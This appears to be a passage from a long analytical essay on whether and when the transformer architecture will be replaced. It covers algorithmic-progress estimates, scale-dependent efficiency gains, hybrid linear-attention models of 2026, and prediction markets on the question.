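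They don't say how often standard breakthroughs happen, although their forecast depends on it. If they are right about what is missing, the rate at which architectures replace each other has little bearing on when AGI arrives. The rate matters far more to people who agree with LeCun and Marcus that language models are the wrong route. But the table counts changes of any kind, and the next one might be a way to process text with less compute that doesn't address their objections.

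### A published count of insights

One published model of AI timelines is based on a count of discoveries, according to a review of forecasts that Epoch AI compiled in late 2022. The model's designers listed the discoveries since 1945 that they considered at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to them, and assumed that discoveries would keep arriving at the same pace. Predicting a date for AGI also requires an estimate of what fraction of the necessary discoveries have already been made.

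The version in the review gives a 4% chance of AGI, or of AI with a comparably large effect on the world, by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2050. Its median date is after the year 3000. Epoch's staff compared five models and gave this one 3% of the weight. They gave half the weight to a model based on the computing power used by brains and evolution.

A straight-line forecast from a list of past discoveries deserves little weight. Even a careful list can show how quickly discoveries have come but not how many are still needed, and the forecast is very sensitive to that number. The straight line also assumes that growing effort will offset growing difficulty.

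A count can also mislead because it gives every qualifying discovery the same weight. If discoveries came twice as often but each brought a quarter of the old gain, the field would appear to speed up even though its rate of progress had halved.

### More research per year

Assuming a steady rate per year means counting a year of research in 2026 the same as a year in 1996, when the field was far smaller. Accounting for growth in research raised Davidson's estimates for Open Philanthropy, and it can completely change the answer here.

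Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubles every five years. The next five years would then contain about as much research as the last thirty. If every unit of research has the same chance of producing a successor, the expected number of further changes by the end of 2031 is about two, and the chance of at least one is 87%. If finding a successor gets harder just as fast as effort grows, the chance stays at 28%.

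The record gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. With research effort doubling every five years, about two thirds of the research since 1996 was done after 2018, yet both changes in language modelling came before then. If the chance of a change were proportional to the amount of research, both would come that early only about one time in ten, compared with about half the time if the chance were the same every year.

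This is weak evidence, since it rests on two events and an invented growth rate. The transformer may also have gone unreplaced only because most of the new researchers were working on it, in which case the search for a successor could speed up quickly if transformers stopped improving.

### From invention to dominance

Some architectures took decades to become the usual choice. The LSTM was introduced in 1997 but did not overtake n-grams in language modelling until about 2016, and it then led for far less time than it had trailed. Convolutional networks took 23 years, from 1989 to 2012. By contrast, recurrent networks took over translation within about two years of their first success there, and the transformer took over language modelling in about one.

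Computing power explains much of the difference. Damavandi and colleagues found that LSTMs were still too slow for the amounts of text that Google used in 2016. N-grams also handled short voice queries well enough that there was little reason to use more computing power. The transformer suited the chips companies already owned. Dating the transformer from the first use of attention in translation lengthens its lag to about four years, still far shorter than the LSTM's.

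The table includes only architectures that have already succeeded. Anything invented since 2014 that needs twenty years to succeed can't be in it yet, so the recent lags were bound to look short. The table therefore isn't good evidence that lags have shrunk for good, or that the next successor will also take a year or two. Some of the slow architectures may already be in the literature but not be worthwhile without different chips or longer texts.

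If a successor takes one or two years to displace the transformer, researchers have until about 2029 or 2030 to invent one that does so by the end of 2031. If it takes as long as the LSTM did, it must have been published by about 2012. Both are possible, and candidates have already been published, including an updated LSTM that matched transformers in *xLSTM* (2024) and had lower training error for the same compute in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025).

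In both earlier waves, the winner would have been hard to pick in advance. The convolutional network, which replaced hand-designed image features, was already 22 years old in 2011, and most people in the field had passed it over. In mid-2016, someone looking for the LSTM's successor would have found attention, as an addition to recurrent networks, but the transformer was still a year away.

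## What the change from LSTMs to transformers did to the pace of progress

If language models improved at about the same rate before and after researchers switched from LSTMs to transformers, the trend probably has broader causes, such as growing compute, and could continue if another architecture replaces the transformer. If the rate depended mainly on the transformer, the years before 2017 are a poor guide to the years since, and progress could slow when transformers reach their limits.

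### A gain that can grow with compute

Researchers compare architectures by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a transformer needs a tenth of an LSTM's training compute to predict text equally well, the gain is 10. Most estimates give one number for each improvement, but the gain can change with the size of the training run.

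Write C for training compute. Under a scaling law, an LSTM has an avoidable error of about aC^(−α) and a transformer one of about bC^(−β), where a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Let G be the gain. An LSTM with compute C then does as well as a transformer with compute C/G, so

aC^(−α) = b(C/G)^(−β)

Solving for G gives

G = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer's exponent β is larger, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves either architecture.

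*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates α at 0.067 for LSTMs and β at 0.093 for transformers. With these values, ten times more compute removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of a transformer's. The transformer's gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so a hundredfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 100^0.28, or 3.6. A transformer that needs an eighth of the LSTM's compute to match it at 10¹⁶ operations would need about one twenty-ninth at 10¹⁸.

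### The historical record

The best-known estimate of past progress came before these experiments and used models that other people had already trained. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 400 models, of which 231 had enough information to use, and compared their prediction errors on two collections of Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of newspaper articles. Its regression assumed that each year of progress in algorithms made a model's parameters and training data worth a fixed percentage more, and estimated the percentages that best fitted the data.

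Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though later papers give the period for this figure as 2012 to 2023. The researchers did not observe a gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold gain, anywhere in the data. Ho has since reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where the interval, recalculated with updated data, is much wider, with efficiency gains of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

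To isolate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. At the same size and with the same amount of data, transformers had 4.6% less avoidable error. Error falls slowly with compute, so an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to match this, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain from nine years of algorithmic progress, so the transformer was equivalent to nearly two of those years.

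They also looked for a change of pace by estimating separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period every time, but the difference was large only when they split the data at the start of 2017. This is weak evidence that the transformer sped up progress, because transformers didn't take over language modelling until 2018, and splitting the data at the start of that year showed only a slight difference. The dataset also has few models from before 2017, and the researchers say the test could easily miss a modest change.

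Leaving the transformers out is a more direct test. When the researchers did this, the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as before, as we would expect if the trend didn't depend on the transformer. But the 95% interval was so wide that it included no progress at all.

### Sevenfold or sixtyfold

Later papers, such as one by Gundlach and colleagues, often credit Ho and colleagues with a much larger figure for the transformer, about 60. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues were quoting earlier work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation system with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers three years of progress on English-to-French translation, while the sevenfold figure is an average over many language models.

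Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the training compute figures in the original transformer paper, which are also for translation. Their upper figure compares one transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, and those networks were convolutional rather than LSTMs. So neither 50 nor 60 contradicts the sevenfold estimate, and 7.2 is the right number to quote from Ho and colleagues' own analysis.

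### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues trained new models to find out where the 22,000-fold gain could have come from. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The newer placement of the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, made training 1.87 times as efficient. A newer way of marking word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple calculation each unit applies to its input, by a factor of 1.17.

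When four changes made since 2017 were undone one at a time, their gains multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33. The researchers compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T. Even including the switch from an LSTM, the total gain at this small scale was 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, raised the total to about 76 and still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

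They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They measured loss, the standard score for prediction error, and subtracted the 1.9 points that they estimated no model could remove. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a remaining loss of 2.5, which takes the LSTM about a hundred times more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much as the transformer. The transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later refinements don't explain the growing gap.

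A second change, in how to divide compute between model size and training text, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised companies to put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times more compute, the older rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text, while the newer one increases both by a factor of about 3.2.

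The estimates of the transformer's gain are much easier to reconcile when scale is taken into account:

| Estimate | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | Published language models, transformers against all others |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | Translation systems of 2017 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | 7.9 | Small models, remaining loss of 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | 29 | Small models, remaining loss of 2.5 |
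| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 77 | Compute typical of 2017 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 352 | Compute typical of 2023 |

At 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues multiply the transformer's 352-fold gain by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and by 2.6 for everything else, for a total of 3,360. They attribute 88% of this to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes that depend on scale, and 72% to the transformer alone. These shares are measured in logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts as twice a tenfold one. The 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large as their total.

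### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The figure of 352 applies to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated further, to about 10²³ operations, and reached a total above 20,000. In his review of that version for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating", although he finds the basic idea persuasive.

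Small errors in the exponents change the estimate a lot over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so their large share is better supported than the total.

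The choice of LSTM could also bias the result. The researchers used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but more layers might help in much larger models. They also note that far less guidance has been published on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The short training passages could bias the result the other way, because each was only 128 word pieces long, which gave transformers little chance to benefit from connecting distant words.

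Two studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite conflict with the central finding. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues and a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and colleagues both found little difference in scaling exponents between architectures. If that is also true of LSTMs and transformers, the gain is the same at every scale and the figure of 352 no longer holds. But a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. The question remains open, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test on language but is very small.

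Language-modelling benchmarks also leave it unclear whether the transformer sped up progress. Scores on the Penn Treebank improved at roughly the same rate from 2014 until the first transformers arrived in late 2017 and 2018. This is weak evidence that the transformer made no difference, because the Penn Treebank has only about a million words of training text, too little to make good use of a large model. We would expect steady improvement on it even if the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

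Gains that grow with scale are hard to see in the regression too, because Ho and colleagues chose a version with the same exponents for every architecture. They also tried letting the exponents differ or change over time. Those versions fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the historical record which description is right.

### Progress without the transformer

If the fitted exponents are right, LSTMs would still have improved with more compute, but more slowly. Their exponent is 0.067, compared with 0.093 for transformers, so the same growth in compute would reduce their avoidable error at 72% of the speed. Progress that took transformers ten years would have taken LSTMs about fourteen, which is a large difference for a forecaster.

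The calculation assumes that nobody would have improved the LSTM after 2017, which is unlikely. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, an updated LSTM beat transformers at equal compute. This suggests that the weak scaling Gundlach and colleagues measured may be a limitation of the plain LSTM rather than of recurrent networks in general. Without the transformer, researchers would have had good reason to look for such improvements sooner.

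But the calculation also assumes that companies could have used just as much compute with LSTMs. It counts arithmetic operations, not how long they take, and LSTMs use chips less efficiently in training. Larger training runs would have taken longer and cost more, so companies might have paid for fewer of them.

The transformer's most important effect may have been to make it easier to use more compute. Ho and colleagues compared a leading LSTM from 2016 with a leading transformer from 2018, and attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger model and only 21% to greater efficiency. They add that their estimate of a sevenfold gain from the transformer could understate its importance if the design also made more compute usable. In that case, the transformer helped cause the growth in compute, and estimates that treat the two as separate give the transformer too little credit.

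### Better data as a rival explanation

Several analyses from 2026 agree that changes to the transformer itself have brought only small gains in efficiency. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, probably total less than tenfold. He thinks the 8-month halving time mostly reflects one switch of architecture whose benefits grew as companies bought more compute. Most of his figures are rough guesses, and he says he has no experience training language models.

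Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the machines and 8 from better data. Other combinations would also multiply to 600, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

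In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data brought a 12-fold gain, while better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. Every recipe was for a transformer, so the 3.7-fold gain directly measures progress within the architecture, at least at that scale.

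Replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data produced a 1.57-fold yearly gain, about half the threefold yearly gain usually attributed to Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han think the difference arises partly because some improvements help only in larger runs. The result fits this scale explanation but doesn't test it. Patel and Han tested their models mostly on multiple-choice questions, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable.

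If better data drives much of the progress, the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs can explain only part of it. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho also considers both explanations important. He points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### Compute as the clock

If efficiency gains depend on scale, calendar time is a poor measure of how much progress to expect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with about four times more compute each year, would gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models would have a constant twofold advantage. If compute only doubled each year, their advantage over the LSTM would grow by roughly 30% a year, even if researchers were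 just as inventive.

This creates a risk of counting the same progress twice. Some forecasters add yearly growth in compute to a yearly gain from better algorithms. If they then use a transformer's scaling law to turn the total into performance, they include the benefit of the transformer's larger exponent, which may already account for part of the yearly algorithmic gain, measured against older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a related weakness, because its estimate of algorithmic progress assumes an equal gain at every scale and it leaves testing that assumption to future work.

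Measuring the transformer's age in training compute rather than years also changes what that age implies. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that rate had held since June 2017, compute would have gone through between six and seven tenfold increases in the transformer's nine and a half years. At the same rate, the next nine and a half years would bring as many more, but if compute only doubled each year, the same growth would take 22 years. So if growth slows that much, a forecaster who applies Lindy's law to the transformer gets a very different date depending on whether they measure its age in years or in compute.

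*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the broadest recent support for basing forecasts on compute. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Greater training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Progress shared across the industry was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, while the compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold. Neil Thompson co-wrote this study and those led by Ho and by Gundlach, so the three aren't fully independent. The data also end before most of the progress in reasoning models.

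Not all of the progress depended on growth in compute, however. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. But almost all of that slower gain came from the one-time switch to transformers, so it doesn't show that efficiency would have kept doubling at that rate.

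Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another reason for caution. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that do better with a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the dependence on scale conclusively established, which is too strong a claim to base on experiments with such small models, but their point about incentives holds either way. If compute grew more slowly, algorithmic progress might therefore slow by less than the past relationship between the two implies.

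The right measure for a forecast also depends on which models it concerns. For the best models of the day, compute has been the better guide. But Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, so anyone who looked only at growth in compute would have badly mispredicted what a small company could train on a fixed budget.

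## Whether the transformer is being displaced now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so the best public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best of these are only a few months behind the leading proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the two groups on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. The first publicly released proprietary model to reach 337 had done so 93 days earlier.

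K3.1 Pro is a hybrid. About a quarter of its layers use full attention, and the rest keep a running summary of the text, as recurrent networks did before 2017. Developers adopted this design mainly because full attention needs a lot of computing resources on long texts.

### Why long texts cost so much

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between words, and then a feed-forward network processes each word separately. The computation for the feed-forward network grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Attention compares each word with itself and every earlier word, so a text of n words takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. A text of a thousand words takes about half a million comparisons, and a text a thousand times as long takes about 500 billion, or a million times as many.

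Transformers also need a lot of memory to process long texts. To avoid repeating work, they store the keys and values of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in a cache. A typical model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or about 330 kilobytes per token in total. At a million tokens, the cache takes up roughly 320 gigabytes, which is more than most hardware can hold, as Dubach points out in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

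This mattered little when a chatbot read a page and wrote a paragraph, but reasoning models write far more before they answer, and AI agents may work through whole collections of documents. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, argues in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that attention's computation, which grows with the square of the text's length, is limiting further gains from longer reasoning. The success of reasoning models has therefore increased the pressure to change their architecture.

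Dubach cites a proof that the computation that attention requires must grow quadratically with the length of the input, however well it is programmed, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Developers save money by replacing full attention with a different calculation.

### Cheaper layers

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the computation in the feed-forward part of a transformer. They replace one large network with many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, has 896 experts and activates 16 at a time. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports in *Understanding Kimi K3's Pretraining* that the model uses about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters on each token, or less than 4%. Mixture-of-experts layers don't change attention, so its computation still grows with the square of the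 text's length.

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V4 combines two versions of it. In one, the model merges the keys and values of each short run of tokens into a single entry, picks the entries that look most relevant, and attends only to those and to the most recent tokens. In the other, it merges much longer runs and attends to all the merged entries. The second version is still quadratic, because doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the number of entries each is compared with, but merging runs of 100 tokens, for example, would cut the comparisons by a factor of 100. On a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model used.

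Linear attention gets rid of the pairwise comparisons altogether. Full attention applies the softmax function to the product of a query and a key, so the model has to calculate every pair. Linear attention applies a simpler function, φ, to the query and the key separately and then multiplies the results. Leaving out a step that rescales the weights, the output for word i is

Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)φ(kⱼ)ᵀ vⱼ = φ(qᵢ) Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ vⱼ

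The query appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum. The remaining sum, S, is a table of fixed size. Each new word adds one term to S, and each query reads from it, so the millionth word takes no more computation than the tenth. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network with a memory of d² + d numbers, where d is the length of a key. So recurrence has returned nine years after the transformer dropped it, in a form that chips can train in parallel.

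Simply adding to the table eventually clutters it. The version in Kimi K3, called Kimi Delta Attention, first looks up what the table already holds for a key and writes only the difference between that and the new value. It also lets different parts of the table fade at different rates, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another hybrid, explains. State-space layers, such as the Mamba layers in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, also update a fixed-size memory at each step. They have different origins from linear attention but are closely related to it mathematically.

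A fixed-size memory limits how much a model can recall exactly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that recalling N unrelated items of b bits each takes at least N × b bits of memory. A memory of 64 numbers with 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, enough for about fifty random six-digit codes. In the paper's test, a small model with a 64-number memory got 99.4% of exact lookups wrong. Adding one layer of full attention brought the error to zero. That layer also added memory, so the two models weren't compared at equal memory, but the result explains why developers keep some full attention.

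Attention has its own weakness. If another standard conjecture holds, a fixed stack of attention layers can't follow some long sequences of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps, without writing out the intermediate steps, whereas some recurrent layers can. A hybrid might therefore be more capable than a pure transformer as well as more efficient, although Chen and colleagues describe industry-wide convergence on hybrids as a conjecture.

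### What developers have chosen

| Model | Year | Total parameters | How it moves information between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2025 | 230 billion | Full attention in all 62 layers |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397 billion | Full attention in one layer in four, linear attention in the rest |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Compressed and sparse attention |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | 428 billion | Sparse attention |
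| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Full attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 |

Kimi K3 keeps almost the same proportion of full attention as Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 140 models, put the usual share in 2026 at about one layer in four. DeepSeek also calls its design "hybrid attention", but the design mixes two kinds of compressed attention and has no linear layers.

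With Kimi K3, critics can no longer object that nobody has tried linear attention at full scale. The model is essentially an enlarged version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in 2025 (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). The design has grown almost sixtyfold in under a year and still works.

The Chinese company MiniMax had a worse experience with hybrids. Its early models combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a simpler kind of linear attention, but it went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but larger ones had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting several separate clues to reach an answer. MiniMax also tried layers that use only a sliding window of recent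 text, but rejected those too, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

Many people concluded that efficient attention had no future. A researcher who blogs as tscholak, and whose team was building hybrids, replied that MiniMax's reasons strengthened the case for them. In May 2026 MiniMax announced sparse attention for M3, and *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports speed-ups at a million tokens of 9.7-fold for reading and 15.6-fold for writing. The return to full attention lasted about seven months, and MiniMax replaced it with another kind of attention rather than with a recurrent layer.

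The failure may have been specific to Lightning Attention, which adds to its memory without correcting it. The developers of AliceAI found that the choice of linear layer matters. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next to Kimi's raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. But nobody has published a test of both Lightning Attention and the newer layers at M2's scale, so this is only a plausible explanation.

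### Comparisons on equal terms

We can't tell from Kimi K3's success how much its architecture contributed. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026) puts the improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 at about 2.5-fold, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training methods. Measuring the architecture's contribution requires comparing two models that differ in little else.

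*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is the largest recent comparison of this kind. It compares a hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same prediction error, and the same accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, with significantly fewer tokens, and it was generally the better model at the end of training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. That is at least a hundred thousand times more than in the controlled experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs, so in this respect the evidence for hybrids over transformers is stronger than the evidence for transformers over LSTMs.

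Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) trained models of 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. A hybrid had the lowest error and a purely recurrent model trained fastest, but the rankings depended on the training settings and on scale. In *Complex KDA* (2026), a modern transformer had an error of 2.163, or 2.137 with a common refinement, compared with 2.105 for a model with no full attention and 2.097 for a hybrid. Most of the hybrid's gain over the transformer in that test came from the linear layers.

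Prediction error on ordinary text can hide serious faults, though. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models with 6.5 billion parameters, of which 350 million were active for each token. After 15 billion tokens of training, the hybrid did better than full attention on average, with a perplexity of 18.6 against 19.6, but worse at the end of texts 32,000 tokens long, with 15.7 against 13.2. With twice as much training, its ordinary perplexity fell to 16.2, but its perplexity at the end of the long texts rose to 621. A change to the linear layers had lowered the long-text figure to 12.4 in the shorter run, so the fault can be fixed, but someone looking only at the ordinary score would have missed it, and MiniMax was misled in a similar way.

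All these results concern hybrids or small models, and no attention-free model is near the top of Raschka's comparison. Even if full attention is being phased out, replacing it in the remaining quarter of layers is proving much harder than replacing it in the other three quarters.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing. Frankle is betting that it will.

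Forecasters have given it very different odds. Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland, posted much the same question there in May 2024. The community's estimate was 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% by November 2025, though only 19 people had made a forecast by then.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much less confident. The site's question *Is attention all you need?* stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader gave up a bet against transformers because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and concentrate on reinforcement learning.

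Both forecasts came from small groups and the wording is ambiguous, so the gap between 98% and 64% is weak evidence of a disagreement about technology. One Manifold trader asked how the question would be resolved if a hybrid won, and a cautious trader might well have bet on an awkward ruling rather than on a breakthrough.

The bet is still open on 5 December 2026, with 27 days left. Frankle looks very likely to win on any ordinary reading, since the strongest models with known designs all use attention. A strict reading would be harder to settle, because the best results come from proprietary models, and no one could apply a precise rule unless their developers revealed how many layers use full attention.

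### When a transformer stops being a transformer

Other markets have tried to define "transformer" precisely. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, moves most of the information between words. Kimi K3 qualifies because all 93 of its layers use attention. If the rule counted only full attention, 26% of its layers would count and K3 would not qualify.

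Under the generous rule, a model with linear attention in every layer would also count as a transformer, although it would be a recurrent network, the kind of model the transformer replaced. A model made entirely of state-space layers might not, even though it works in nearly the same way. This problem came up on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, where a trader asked whether Mamba was a transformer. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the required parts and the permitted changes to them, but its creator still reserves the final decision for himself. That market stood at 63%.

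Other parts of the transformer have changed along with attention. Raschka notes that Kimi K3 no longer adds signals to mark word positions. Multiple expert networks have replaced the single feed-forward network. The connections that carry information from one layer to the next now use a form of attention to weight the earlier layers. The model is still a stack of layers that alternately mix information between words and process each word separately, and some of the mixing layers still use full attention.

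A more useful test for forecasters is how much carries over from the old design to the new one. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to turn a trained transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers keep full attention, replacing the others, and training the model further to recover its performance. A company with a good transformer can therefore change its architecture without starting again. Google's first transformers did not reuse its trained LSTMs in this way. By this test, hybrids continue the transformer, while a model that made existing weights, software and experience useless would displace it.

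Whether hybrids count as a new architecture has a large effect on forecasts from the historical record, even though the models are the same either way. Language modelling has changed architecture twice in 30 years, which gives a 28% chance of another change within five years. Counting hybrids as a third change raises it to 39%. The effect is larger under Lindy's law, which gives a nine-and-a-half-year-old transformer a 66% chance of lasting another five years. If the leading architecture is instead the hybrid, counted from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next in September 2025, its chance of lasting that long is 20%.

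### Who is looking for a successor

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI. He had helped lead Google's Gemini models, and Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal to bring him back from his own company. In *Transformer Founder Noam Shazeer Leaves Google to Join OpenAI*, the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) treats the move as part of a race to find the next architecture. It argues that transformers are poor at keeping track of a changing situation, and that their written reasoning is more like rereading old notes than having a memory they can update.

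Shazeer's appointment is good evidence that OpenAI takes architecture seriously, but weaker evidence that a successor is close. He was also an early advocate of mixture-of-experts layers, which became one of the most successful improvements to the transformer, and in 2016 he was still improving n-grams. Someone with that record might as easily improve the transformer as replace it. The appointment does count against Alexander's assumption that labs will mostly ignore alternatives until transformers stop improving.

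Llion Jones, another of the paper's authors and now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, is more impatient. VentureBeat's *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers* reported his view. His boredom is weak evidence that transformers have reached their limits, though it may affect what talented people choose to work on.

Some newer companies have concrete alternatives to the transformer. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that the company is developing models that reason through internal numbers instead of written words and learn from experience after training. *Transformer Architecture Hits a Bottleneck*, by the Chinese technology site ITBear (2026), reports that another design, Mobius, matches a transformer with 60% of the data. If that saving held in a frontier model,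 it would cut training compute by 40%, which would be valuable but smaller than the gain Moonshot reports for Kimi K3.

### The transformer's advantages

Full attention is mostly large matrix multiplications, and engineers have had nine years to adapt chips and software to it. New designs therefore start at a disadvantage even when they need fewer operations. In the *Systolic Linear Attention* experiments, which used Google's TPU chips, a training step took 362 milliseconds with full attention and 352 with the standard hybrid, a 3% saving. After the researchers redesigned the linear layers to suit the chip, a step took 320 milliseconds, 12% less than with full attention.

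Moonshot also had to write new low-level software for its linear layers. The Chinese outlet Ifeng Technology (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Officially Open-Sourced* that, on one Nvidia chip, this software processes input 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the existing open-source version. Gains this large suggest that early versions of a new architecture can run much slower than they need to. A lab that tests an architecture for a few weeks may therefore reject it because its software is slow.

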